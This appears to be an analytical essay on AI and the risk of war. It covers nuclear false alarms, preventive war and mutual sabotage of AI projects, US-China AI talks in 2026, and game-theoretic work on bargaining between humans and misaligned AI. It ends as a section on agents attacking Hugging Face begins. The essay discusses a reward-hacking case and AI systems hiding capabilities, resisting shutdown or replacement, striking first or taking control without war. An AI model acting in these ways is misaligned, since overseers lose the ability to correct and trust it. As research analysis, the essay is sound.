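In September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

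Petrov considered how likely an attack was in the first place. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and a real attack comes on one night in 100,000. Over 100,000 nights, the system will give about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis where the chance of attack is one in 100 each night, the same alarm has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. A sceptical reviewer is therefore most useful in calm times and has a much harder job in a crisis.

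Software could also make this calculation if its designers gave it good estimates. But Petrov also had to suspect that the warning system was wrong in a way its designers had not foreseen. The models in Payne's game did badly at something similar when they mistook accidents for deliberate attacks, although they had no second source to check, as Petrov did with radar.

Petrov's case is a good argument for keeping people in the warning process, but it doesn't show how reliable they are. He was right about one alarm, and an officer who is right only half the time would have had an even chance of doing the same. We are also more likely to know about the successes, because if an officer had passed on a false alarm and a war had followed, there might be nobody left to study the case. Payne makes a similar point about the nuclear taboo, which may look stronger than it is because every crisis we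 can study ended without nuclear war.

Petrov was not the last safeguard either. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. Other human reviewers have done worse, including those who failed to check the school in Minab. A reviewer who dismisses alarms too readily could also dismiss a real attack.

### Promises about human control

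Seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have promised, in varying terms, to keep people in charge of any decision to use them, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

Other countries have no reliable way to check this. Satellite photographs of missile silos don't show what software runs in a command bunker or how much a general relies on it. Inspectors who could examine that software might also learn how to deceive or disable it, so governments have a strong reason to keep them out. Even an honest inspection would only show how the system worked that day, and a government could change it once a crisis began.

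Leaders have a reason to keep the promise even without inspections, because few would want a machine to start a nuclear war on their behalf. But they may also see an advantage in giving up some control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems can make nuclear threats more believable by reducing human control.

The promise also mainly covers who decides to use the weapons, and hardly covers who interprets the warning data or drafts the options. A president who ordered a strike because a language model had misread an accident as an attack would still have kept the promise. Governments could extend it to warnings and advice, but the extended promise would be even harder to verify, because a model can influence a decision through a summary that nobody outside the room sees.

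## War between states over who builds advanced AI

States could go to war over AI even if no AI takes part in the fighting. A government that expects a rival's AI project to make that rival much stronger may start a preventive war while it can still win. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

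### A shift in power

Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight now, the winner gets both prizes, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The declining state would win that war with probability 0.8. If it waits, the rising state will finish its AI project, and the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 0.2.

Fighting now gives the declining state 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 on average. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer it the whole first prize, which is worth 1. But in the second period, the rising state could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting over the remaining prize. It won't accept less than that, so the declining state can keep at most 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to the declining state, so it attacks.

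Both states would do better than they could expect to from a war now if they agreed to give the declining state all of the first prize and 0.6 of the second. The declining state would get 1.6 instead of 1.5, and the rising state would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. The rising state would promise this today. But once it is stronger, it can get 0.7 by fighting instead of the promised 0.4, so the declining state has no reason to believe the promise.

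A smaller shift would not cause a war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, it could keep up to 0.6 of the second prize, making peace worth up to 1.6. With these costs, it attacks only if it expects its chance to fall below 0.4. Doubt about whether the project will succeed also favours peace. If the project fails, the declining state stays strong and can keep up to 0.9 of the second prize, so it attacks only if it thinks the project has more than a two-thirds chance of success. The declining state would also accept peace if war cost each side more than 0.2, even though its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.8 to 0.2.

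Governments have had to decide before whether to attack a rival that was growing more powerful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack, so leaders can see a rival's power growing and still decide that the consequences of attacking would be too severe.

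### The threat of mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI before becoming Meta's chief AI officer. They think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could shift power very quickly, because thousands of copies of an AI that does research could work on the next generation of AI. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.

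A state with advanced AI might learn to find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that works. The rival could then no longer retaliate, so its nuclear weapons would protect it much less. The rival also has reason to fear that the AI will escape its makers' control, which would endanger everyone. A promise to share the gains wouldn't remove this second fear, since a state that has lost control of its AI can't keep its promises.

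Hendrycks and colleagues expect worried states to sabotage their rivals' AI projects. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. In the power-shift example, sabotage might prevent a war. If the declining state can easily stop the project, its chance of winning stays at 0.8, so it has no need to fight now. A rising state that foresees this has little to gain from starting the project.

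The paper sets out an example of an escalation ladder, from the mildest response to the most severe.

| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Spying | Read developers' messages and break into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Steal a trained model, or quietly spoil a training run |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or attack a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Bomb a data centre or its power plant |
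| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this standoff is already the default between the AI superpowers and doesn't require a treaty, though states would have to maintain it carefully. Whether it would keep the peace depends on what each side can detect, whether it can tell who attacked it, and whether both sides know which projects would provoke an attack.

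Some parts of a rival's AI project look easy to detect. According to the paper, one unknown flaw in the software of an iPhone or of Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Satellites can see large data centres, and burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and might cost several hundred billion dollars in total. But a satellite photograph doesn't show what the chips inside are doing, and the same chips can serve ordinary customers or train a dangerous model. A better training method might not be visible from outside. A state therefore risks sabotaging a harmless project if it acts before it is certain, or acting too late if it waits.

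Attribution is harder, and the paper gives it little attention. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which the paper treats as useful cover for a cyberattack. But if the victim thinks it has a software bug, the sabotage delays the project without deterring anyone. Conversely, a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for a real bug. A third country could also attack one side's project and let the other take the blame.

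"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that each side's readiness to sabotage be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. A victim would then know why a rival might have attacked, but not which rival did. The paper also warns, in its discussion of terrorism, that AI could make cyberattacks harder to trace, which would raise the risk of escalation between great powers.

The red lines are also vague, because an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event that both sides would recognise. According to the paper, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. The most nervous rival would then set the limit for everyone, and the state building the AI might not know where that limit was. The paper recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and that inspections be used to distinguish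 dangerous projects from everyday AI services. It suggests that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a facility was keeping to agreed limits, though it describes this idea as speculative.

### Objections and replies

The main objection is that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that this risk could grow as security improves. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

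Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and that states should improve their cyberattacks so they don't have to resort to bombs. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would not endanger a city. These measures would make an attack less deadly, but they don't ensure that cyberattacks will keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI developers to protect their models from theft by terrorists, but this would probably keep out some of a rival state's spies too, and so make the mildest forms of sabotage harder.

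The threat of sabotage also has to be mutual. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that a standoff of this kind may be the default, but says it would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. If one state were much better at protecting its own data centres, it could sabotage its rival's project and continue its own.

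The same paper gives historical precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. These show that states do sabotage dangerous projects. They are weaker evidence of mutual deterrence, because neither target could do the same to the saboteurs' programmes, whereas the United States and China could both retaliate.

More broadly, the authors reply that the alternatives are worse. They expect a voluntary halt to fail because no state could check that the others had stopped. They also argue that an American crash programme to build superintelligence first would provoke China to act against it. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and hope that fear of sabotage will give states a reason to accept inspections. *Against racing to AGI* grants that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down.

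Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) convincingly describes what frightened governments would be tempted to do. The claim that the result would be stable is much weaker, because states practicing nuclear deterrence threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state has to attack first whenever threats fail to stop a project.

### Why AI may not make war more likely

The Metasophist's blog essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not greatly increase the chance of war if its makers controlled it. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The essay first considers why AGI might make war more likely. Copies of an AGI would cost almost nothing, and leaders might believe they could confine a war to computer networks, so they might expect to lose less by fighting. A promise not to attack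 would also be hard to enforce if nobody could detect attacks.

The essay then considers fast and slow AI development. If AI improves itself very quickly, one state gains a permanent lead and the others can do little about it, so none of them would fight. A leading state might still want to strike a challenger about to overtake it, but it would have to fear nuclear retaliation. If AI improves slowly, several states will have systems of similar quality, and a small lead gives none of them much reason to attack.

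AI could also help defenders more than attackers. The essay cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expects AI to strengthen computer defences because they now depend heavily on people. It also cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1958 that races to build better weapons lead to war less often than races to build more of them. In a race for quality, a breakthrough can overturn any lead.

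In the power-shift example, these arguments apply because slow progress keeps the shift in power small and the threat of nuclear retaliation makes war very destructive. Either can be enough to keep the peace. The most dangerous case is progress at a speed between the essay's two, when the shift is large enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to see it coming and act.

The threat of nuclear retaliation is also less likely to prevent war when the first move is small. A government that would never launch an all-out attack to stop an AI project might still corrupt a training run, assuming that nobody would start a nuclear war over damaged software. The victim could then respond by attacking a power grid, and the two could end up in a war that neither wanted. The essay's own conclusion is that war could become more likely if states cannot see each other's capabilities or detect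 each other's intrusions.

Kempkey and colleagues find the historical evidence mixed. Arms races do not reliably lead to war. They also cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who doubts that the competition over military AI is an arms race, partly because spending on it is still too low. But they cite other research that found arms races are most dangerous between states that are already rivals, as the United States and China are.

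### Small wars that draw in great powers

Great powers could also end up fighting each other because of somebody else's war. Kempkey and her co-authors build two models of how this might happen. The first, Model A, follows individual conflicts step by step:

*great-power wars = small conflicts × share with great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate dangerously × (1 − share that the powers then calm down)*

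The paper doesn't put numbers into this formula, so the figures below are invented to show how it works. Suppose ten new small conflicts begin each year.

| | Starting case | More involvement and escalation | Worse crisis management as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers on opposite sides | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Dangerous escalation | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Crises calmed | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Great-power wars a year | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

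In the starting case, great powers are on opposite sides of two conflicts a year, and one of these conflicts becomes a dangerous crisis about every five years. One in 50 of these crises leads to war, which gives 0.004 wars a year, or one every 250 years. The last column differs from the one before it only in crisis management. Diplomats still calm 94 per cent of dangerous crises, down from 98, but the share that leads to war rises from 2 to 6 per cent, so the number of wars triples.

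The Cold War is the best evidence against a high risk. The superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of proxy wars, yet none of these led to a direct war between the two. But this record is weak evidence of how well crisis management worked. In the starting case, there would be eight dangerous crises in 40 years, and the chance of getting through all of them without a great-power war would be about 85 per cent. If diplomats could calm only 90 per cent of crises, the yearly risk would be five times as high, but the chance of getting through all eight would still be 43 per cent.

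Kempkey and colleagues think the danger was high and people managed it, sometimes only barely. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally, opponents escalated anyway in 41 per cent. Leaders usually had hours to decide and could talk to each other directly, and states could keep some distance from the groups they armed. AI could weaken these protections by speeding up decisions and spreading convincing fakes, but it could also improve early warning.

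Great powers could be drawn into conflicts in several places today. If China attacked a Philippine ship near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, for example, the United States might have to respond under its defence treaty with the Philippines. But backing a proxy can also help a state avoid a direct war. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much worse in 2022, when Russia stopped relying on them and invaded.

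Model B estimates how small wars affect relations between the great powers in general, without modelling individual conflicts. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the share that lead to war, and then by an "instability effect". An effect of 1 means small wars make no difference, and an effect of 1.25 means they raise the risk of great-power war by a quarter. Small wars can raise the risk by straining alliances, spreading disinformation, or giving armies a place to test AI weapons. Ukraine's Avengers system, which searches drone footage for Russian targets, flags about 12,000 a week. Rivals that see such results may want the same technology, so a small war could also speed up the race that makes preventive war tempting.

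The study concludes that more small wars would probably make a great-power war more likely as AI advances, though perhaps only slightly. It also concludes that the skills people learn in small wars would likely increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism. For example, Mexican cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, although the rise began before those reports.

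These verbal judgements say whether a risk will rise but don't estimate by how much. Kempkey and colleagues do not model how the pathways affect each other. They also decline to estimate the direct risk of great-power war, so they can't tell whether small wars are within a factor of ten of that risk in importance. If small wars caused 0.004 great-power wars a year, as in the starting case, that rate would be within a factor of ten of a direct risk of 0.01 a year but not of 0.1.

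### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to talk about some of these dangers. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first round in the United States in September, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

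On 25 September, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate "communication channel" for incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel, and InfoCom points out that it also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

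In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without anyone's permission. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be before they notify the other side. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

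Such a channel could help with attribution. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese data centre by accident, Washington could say so before Beijing concluded it was sabotage. The models in Payne's nuclear game never did this after an accident. But a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so Beijing would need evidence, such as records of what the agent did. Those records might reveal how the model works, and Triolo said whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

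The channel does not address the shift in power itself, which the two governments are still competing over. In the week of the leaders' next meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Washington sees this as slowing a rising rival. But if Beijing comes to believe the restrictions will leave it permanently behind, China becomes the declining state in the example, with a reason to act early.

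Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

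Even if both sides kept this agreement perfectly, it would not rule out a preventive war, because people would order the strike on a rival's data centres. Bessent's plan for the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release might do more to prevent one. He said in a speech on 10 November that he expected this exchange to happen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they also shared some of the results, each would have a better idea of how close the other was to a dangerous system. The two countries scheduled their next round of talks for 27 November.

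## Would AI systems and humanity go to war? The bargaining argument

A government that fears a rival's AI project can at least bargain with another government. If an AI system had goals that conflicted with people's, humanity would have to bargain with the AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's bargaining model to that case. He sees a significant chance of war even though both sides would gain from a deal, because humans and AI systems would find it unusually hard to agree on one and keep it. He doesn't put a number on that chance.

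### Three assumptions

The argument covers only AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity.

Conflicting goals could arise by accident, because developers don't write goals into an AI system directly. They reward it during training, and it may learn to pursue something other than what they meant. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) retells a well-known case in which researchers trained a program to race a boat in a video game by rewarding it for hitting objects along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same objects repeatedly, and never finished the race. Even a harmless goal could cause conflict, since an AI can pursue almost any goal better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off.

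Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will decide and planning accordingly. An AI without this ability would not anticipate a shutdown, so people could stop it fairly easily.

The third assumption, about power, is the most restrictive. People could switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one would have as little reason to bargain with humanity as a person has to bargain with ants.

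### When each side expects to win

Suppose an AI and humanity dispute a prize worth 1, and war would cost each side 0.1. The AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8, so it expects 0.7 from war and demands at least that much. Humans put the AI's chance at only 0.4 and their own at 0.6, so they expect 0.5 from war and offer the AI at most 0.5. No division satisfies both sides, so they fight. The table compares this case (second row) with three others.

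| AI's estimate of its chance | Humans' estimate of the AI's chance | Cost to each side | AI demands at least | Humans offer at most | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Yes |

A deal becomes impossible when the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of that chance by more than the two sides' costs added together. In the last row, the sides disagree just as much, but each underrates itself, which makes a deal easier. Uncertainty about who would win can therefore cause a war only if both sides are optimistic about their own chances.

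(Goldstein's own version has war destroy a share of the prize instead of costing each side a fixed amount. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the AI in the second row demands at least 0.64 and humans offer at most 0.52, so there is still no deal.)

Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds of winning would be hard to judge. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war. Humans and AI systems have never fought one, and they might fight over computer networks more than land. Weapons would also affect the two sides differently, since a pathogen that kills people does nothing to a computer. Researchers often cannot predict how a trained system will behave in a situation unlike its training.

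All of this could leave both sides equally unsure, so Goldstein also has to explain why they would disagree about the odds. AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently from humans. People used to obedient software may assume that an AI could never beat them. If humans put the AI's chance of winning at zero, they offer at most 0.1, while an AI that puts its chance at one in four demands at least 0.15, so no deal satisfies both. Bluffs are also harder to detect when nobody knows what the AI can do.

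I expect some of this disagreement to shrink over time. A careful party treats its opponent's confidence as evidence and revises its own estimate. Developers can also put an AI through thousands of tests, which no general can do with an enemy army. But the tests help only if the AI shows its full abilities, and a system that reasons strategically might hide them until it is strong enough to resist.

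### Deals that change the balance of power

Even if both sides agreed on the odds today, those odds would probably change. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining power because developers can improve them fairly predictably with more data and computation. Some abilities have also appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI may increasingly help to build better AI. Humanity would then be like the declining state in the earlier example. It might start a preventive war by trying to switch the AI off, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

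Sudden gains in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argued that rational parties may be able to keep adjusting a deal while power shifts gradually. When power shifts suddenly, they have no time to adjust the deal or find allies.

Some of the most obvious peace terms would change the balance of power. Suppose humans offer an AI resources if it accepts an off-switch. Once it has accepted, they can win any later dispute by threatening to use the switch, so the AI cannot rely on them to keep supplying the resources. If a deal instead lets the AI improve itself, the AI could later use its new abilities to take more than it was promised. Goldstein compares these cases to two states bargaining over high ground that would give whichever side held it a military advantage.

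An individual AI system may be a declining party too. AI systems in general are becoming more powerful, but a particular model may expect its developer to replace it with a better one. If it wants to act on its own goals, it may have to do so soon.

### Limits that both sides recognise

States at war often hold back because both sides recognise the same limits. The strategist Thomas Schelling called these focal points, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them without discussion. For example, people who are offered a prize if they all name the same positive number without talking tend to choose 1. In war, a shoreline, a border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. China and the United States fought each other in Korea but did not carry the war into each other's territory.

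Goldstein uses payoffs to show why such expectations matter. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the other side holds back by fighting only a limited war. Holding back is then worth 0.4*q*, while total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). Holding back is better only if *q* is above one half, so each side needs to think that the other will probably hold back too, and a focal point can give it that confidence.

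A war between humans and AI would lack many of the usual focal points. A state spares its enemy's cities partly to protect its own, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory to protect. A ban on biological weapons would protect only the human side. Some data centres are in or near cities, so even an attack on the AI's hardware could kill many people.

An AI trained on human writing would probably know where people draw these lines, but it would still need a reason to respect them. If it had nothing similar at stake, humans could not offer equal restraint in return. The lack of focal points therefore explains why a war might become total better than it explains why one would start. Escalation affects how dangerous conflict between humans and AI is, because a short fight over a few data centres would fall far below either threshold of catastrophe.

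### Testing, caps and citizenship

To help the two sides agree on the odds, Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily useful abilities, more research into how AI systems work inside, and wargames that include AI. He also recommends designing AI systems to analyse evidence more as people do.

To prevent power shifts, he would limit how fast capabilities grow and restrict the use of AI to improve AI. Humans can impose these limits without an AI's consent until it is strong enough to resist, although rival companies and governments would still have to agree with each other. Once the AI can resist, the limits become one more deal that changes the balance of power.

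To create focal points, Goldstein borrows the "price list" that the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955. Humans would announce in advance what the AI side would lose for each kind of attack, perhaps by matching every human city with a particular group of computers. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that any war might stay close to a border.

His most ambitious proposal is to give AI systems political standing, either as citizens of existing democracies or in a democratic state of their own. The proposal relies on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never go to war with each other. Citizenship might also lead AI systems to identify with their own countries more than with one another.

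The evidence for the democratic peace comes from human voters, but an AI with a vote could quickly create a million more voters by copying itself. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AI, but they oppose giving it a right to reproduce, because copies could soon outnumber people. A separate AI state also conflicts with another of Goldstein's suggestions, to build AI systems so differently from one another that they find it hard to act together, because a state would give them a government through which to coordinate.

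### From mutual attack to trade

Goldstein thinks trade could make peace more valuable, an idea he develops with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. According to *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post on the same subject, there is almost no other formal game theory about humans and AGI.

Under present law, an AI system is property. Its owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would support this. A company has good reason to do so if the AI's goals differ from its own, since the AI would be using expensive computers for something the company doesn't want. The AI also has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with invented payoffs.

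| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever humans do, the AI therefore does better by attacking, and the same is true of humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

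Laws that punish an AI for violence would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version, companies may not delete the AI but can still make it work for them, which gives it 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AI alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. Humans also give something up by granting the right, so the AI would suspect that they meant to withdraw it later.

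Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. A court could enforce that agreement, but not a promise by the AI never to destroy humanity, because no court would be left if the AI broke it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems, like corporations, should be able to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who harms them.

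In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would bring. Each side then does best to keep the peace if it expects the other to do so, but it still does better to attack if it expects an attack, as in Schelling's problem of limited war. The two must therefore also trust each other. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help show the AI that humans intended to trade.

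The result depends heavily on how patient the parties are. Salib and Goldstein write that if the parties value later gains less than earlier ones, they would generally need more exchanges. That is true only if the discount from one exchange to the next is below 0.06 per cent. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is better. The same arithmetic applies if each exchange carries a small risk of being the last, perhaps because the company might replace the AI. Trade could still be better if the gains grew fast enough, which Salib and Goldstein think is possible.

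They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. But all these people had something to offer each other, which might not be true of humans and a very capable AI.

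Salib and Goldstein answer with the theory of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in legal fees. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its computers while it did more valuable work.

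This works only if the AI's scarcest resource is something people can do without. If it is short of chips, hiring people saves chips. But if it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it may prefer to take their energy and let them starve.

### An AI with little to fear

Very large differences in power are the hardest problem for both papers. Suppose an AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose only 0.001 of what is at stake by fighting. It would demand at least 0.989, leaving humans with at most 0.011. A bargain is still possible in theory, but humans would get almost nothing, and the AI would lose little by refusing it.

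Neither paper claims to solve this. Goldstein excludes such systems from his argument, and Salib and Goldstein write of them that "We are dead either way". They reply that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach this point. It would need to win with little loss to itself, and so fast that people could not destroy their own power stations and factories before they lost. It would also have to gain nothing from human work. A more capable AI might gain more from trade, because its own time and chips would be worth more.

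A reader commenting on a forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* rejects the idea that "human level" is a wide range. If AI moves through that range in a few months, there will hardly be time to pass laws, let alone complete thousands of exchanges. If progress is slow, or governments cap it, bargaining has a much better chance. The case for bargaining therefore depends on how fast AI develops, which neither paper can settle.

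### Who would the parties be?

Another reader objects that the argument treats AI systems as one party and humans as another. Goldstein replies that war requires only one AI, or a group acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. Such a group might start with strikes against the companies that use AI workers, then pool money and set up its own police. It might also fight a guerrilla war inside a weak state without having a government. Salib and Goldstein add that millions of copies of an AI with identical goals might act as a single party if they could coordinate.

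These replies about AI are plausible, but a bigger problem for the argument is that no person or institution can make a promise for all of humanity. One government might reach a deal with an AI, and another government or a frightened company might then break it. Some people might also side with the AI, as a minority does in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

The people who decide to attack may not suffer the consequences. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company keeps the benefit of shutting down a misaligned AI, while everyone else shares the risk that it retaliates. Fearon's basic model leaves out decision-makers who are shielded from the harm a conflict causes.

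A third objection is that an AI may be no more open to negotiation than a hurricane or an asteroid. Goldstein rules this out by assuming that the AI reasons strategically. If that assumption is wrong, the AI might still kill many people, but bargaining theory would be no help in stopping it.

### Losing without a war

An AI might be able to take control without a war by making itself indispensable, buying influence, or persuading people to hand over decisions one at a time. Goldstein's argument doesn't cover this, because he defines war as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict. Salib and Goldstein's model does cover it, because they count anything the AI does to stop humans from pursuing their goals as an attack.

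The broad definition weakens their case for peace, however. They argue that an attack would waste resources and kill workers the AI could have traded with. A bloodless takeover might do neither, because the AI could keep the power stations running and the people working without pay. It would then have little reason to prefer trade unless people could resist or worked better when free.

Under the bargaining model, humans could also lose without a war. A side that expects defeat may give up nearly everything to avoid fighting, and both sides would be acting rationally. Humanity could then permanently lose control of its future, which would be an existential catastrophe even without the mass deaths of a global catastrophe.

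### Do rights give AI too much power?

Contract and property rights would let an AI become rich, and it could spend its money on weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could make matters worse. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully until it no longer needed people, then attack once they had no chance of winning.

They propose attaching duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. It would have to report how it used its computers, and would have no general right to privacy. Penalties would depend on how far a violation moved the AI towards uncontrollable power, even if it had harmed no one yet. Fines could work at this stage because the AI would have property and future income to lose. People would also invest in their own defences, so that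 an AI would still lose a lot by attacking them.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving rights to a moderately powerful AI is still safer than withholding them, because without rights conflict is "practically assured". That conclusion follows from the payoffs they chose, and they acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, including ones in which both sides can refrain from attacking without any new rights. In those cases, giving the AI property would be unnecessary for peace and might add to the danger.

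Even if war is otherwise certain, delaying it by granting the AI rights isn't always better for humans. Suppose they would have an even chance of winning a war today and no chance once the AI had grown rich. Granting rights would then improve their chance of survival only if the probability of a later attack were below one half. The duties are meant to keep that probability low, but courts would have to enforce them against an AI that was getting better at hiding what it did.

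## AI agents acting against people: the incidents of 2026

No AI system yet has the power Goldstein's argument assumes, but AI agents have already attacked a company without being told to. An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer by itself, often for hours or days. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing agents' hacking skills when about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

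Two accounts published on 26 August give the most detail. OpenAI's technical report covers the break-in and the company's response. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay METR for the work, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report.

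### The attack on Hugging Face

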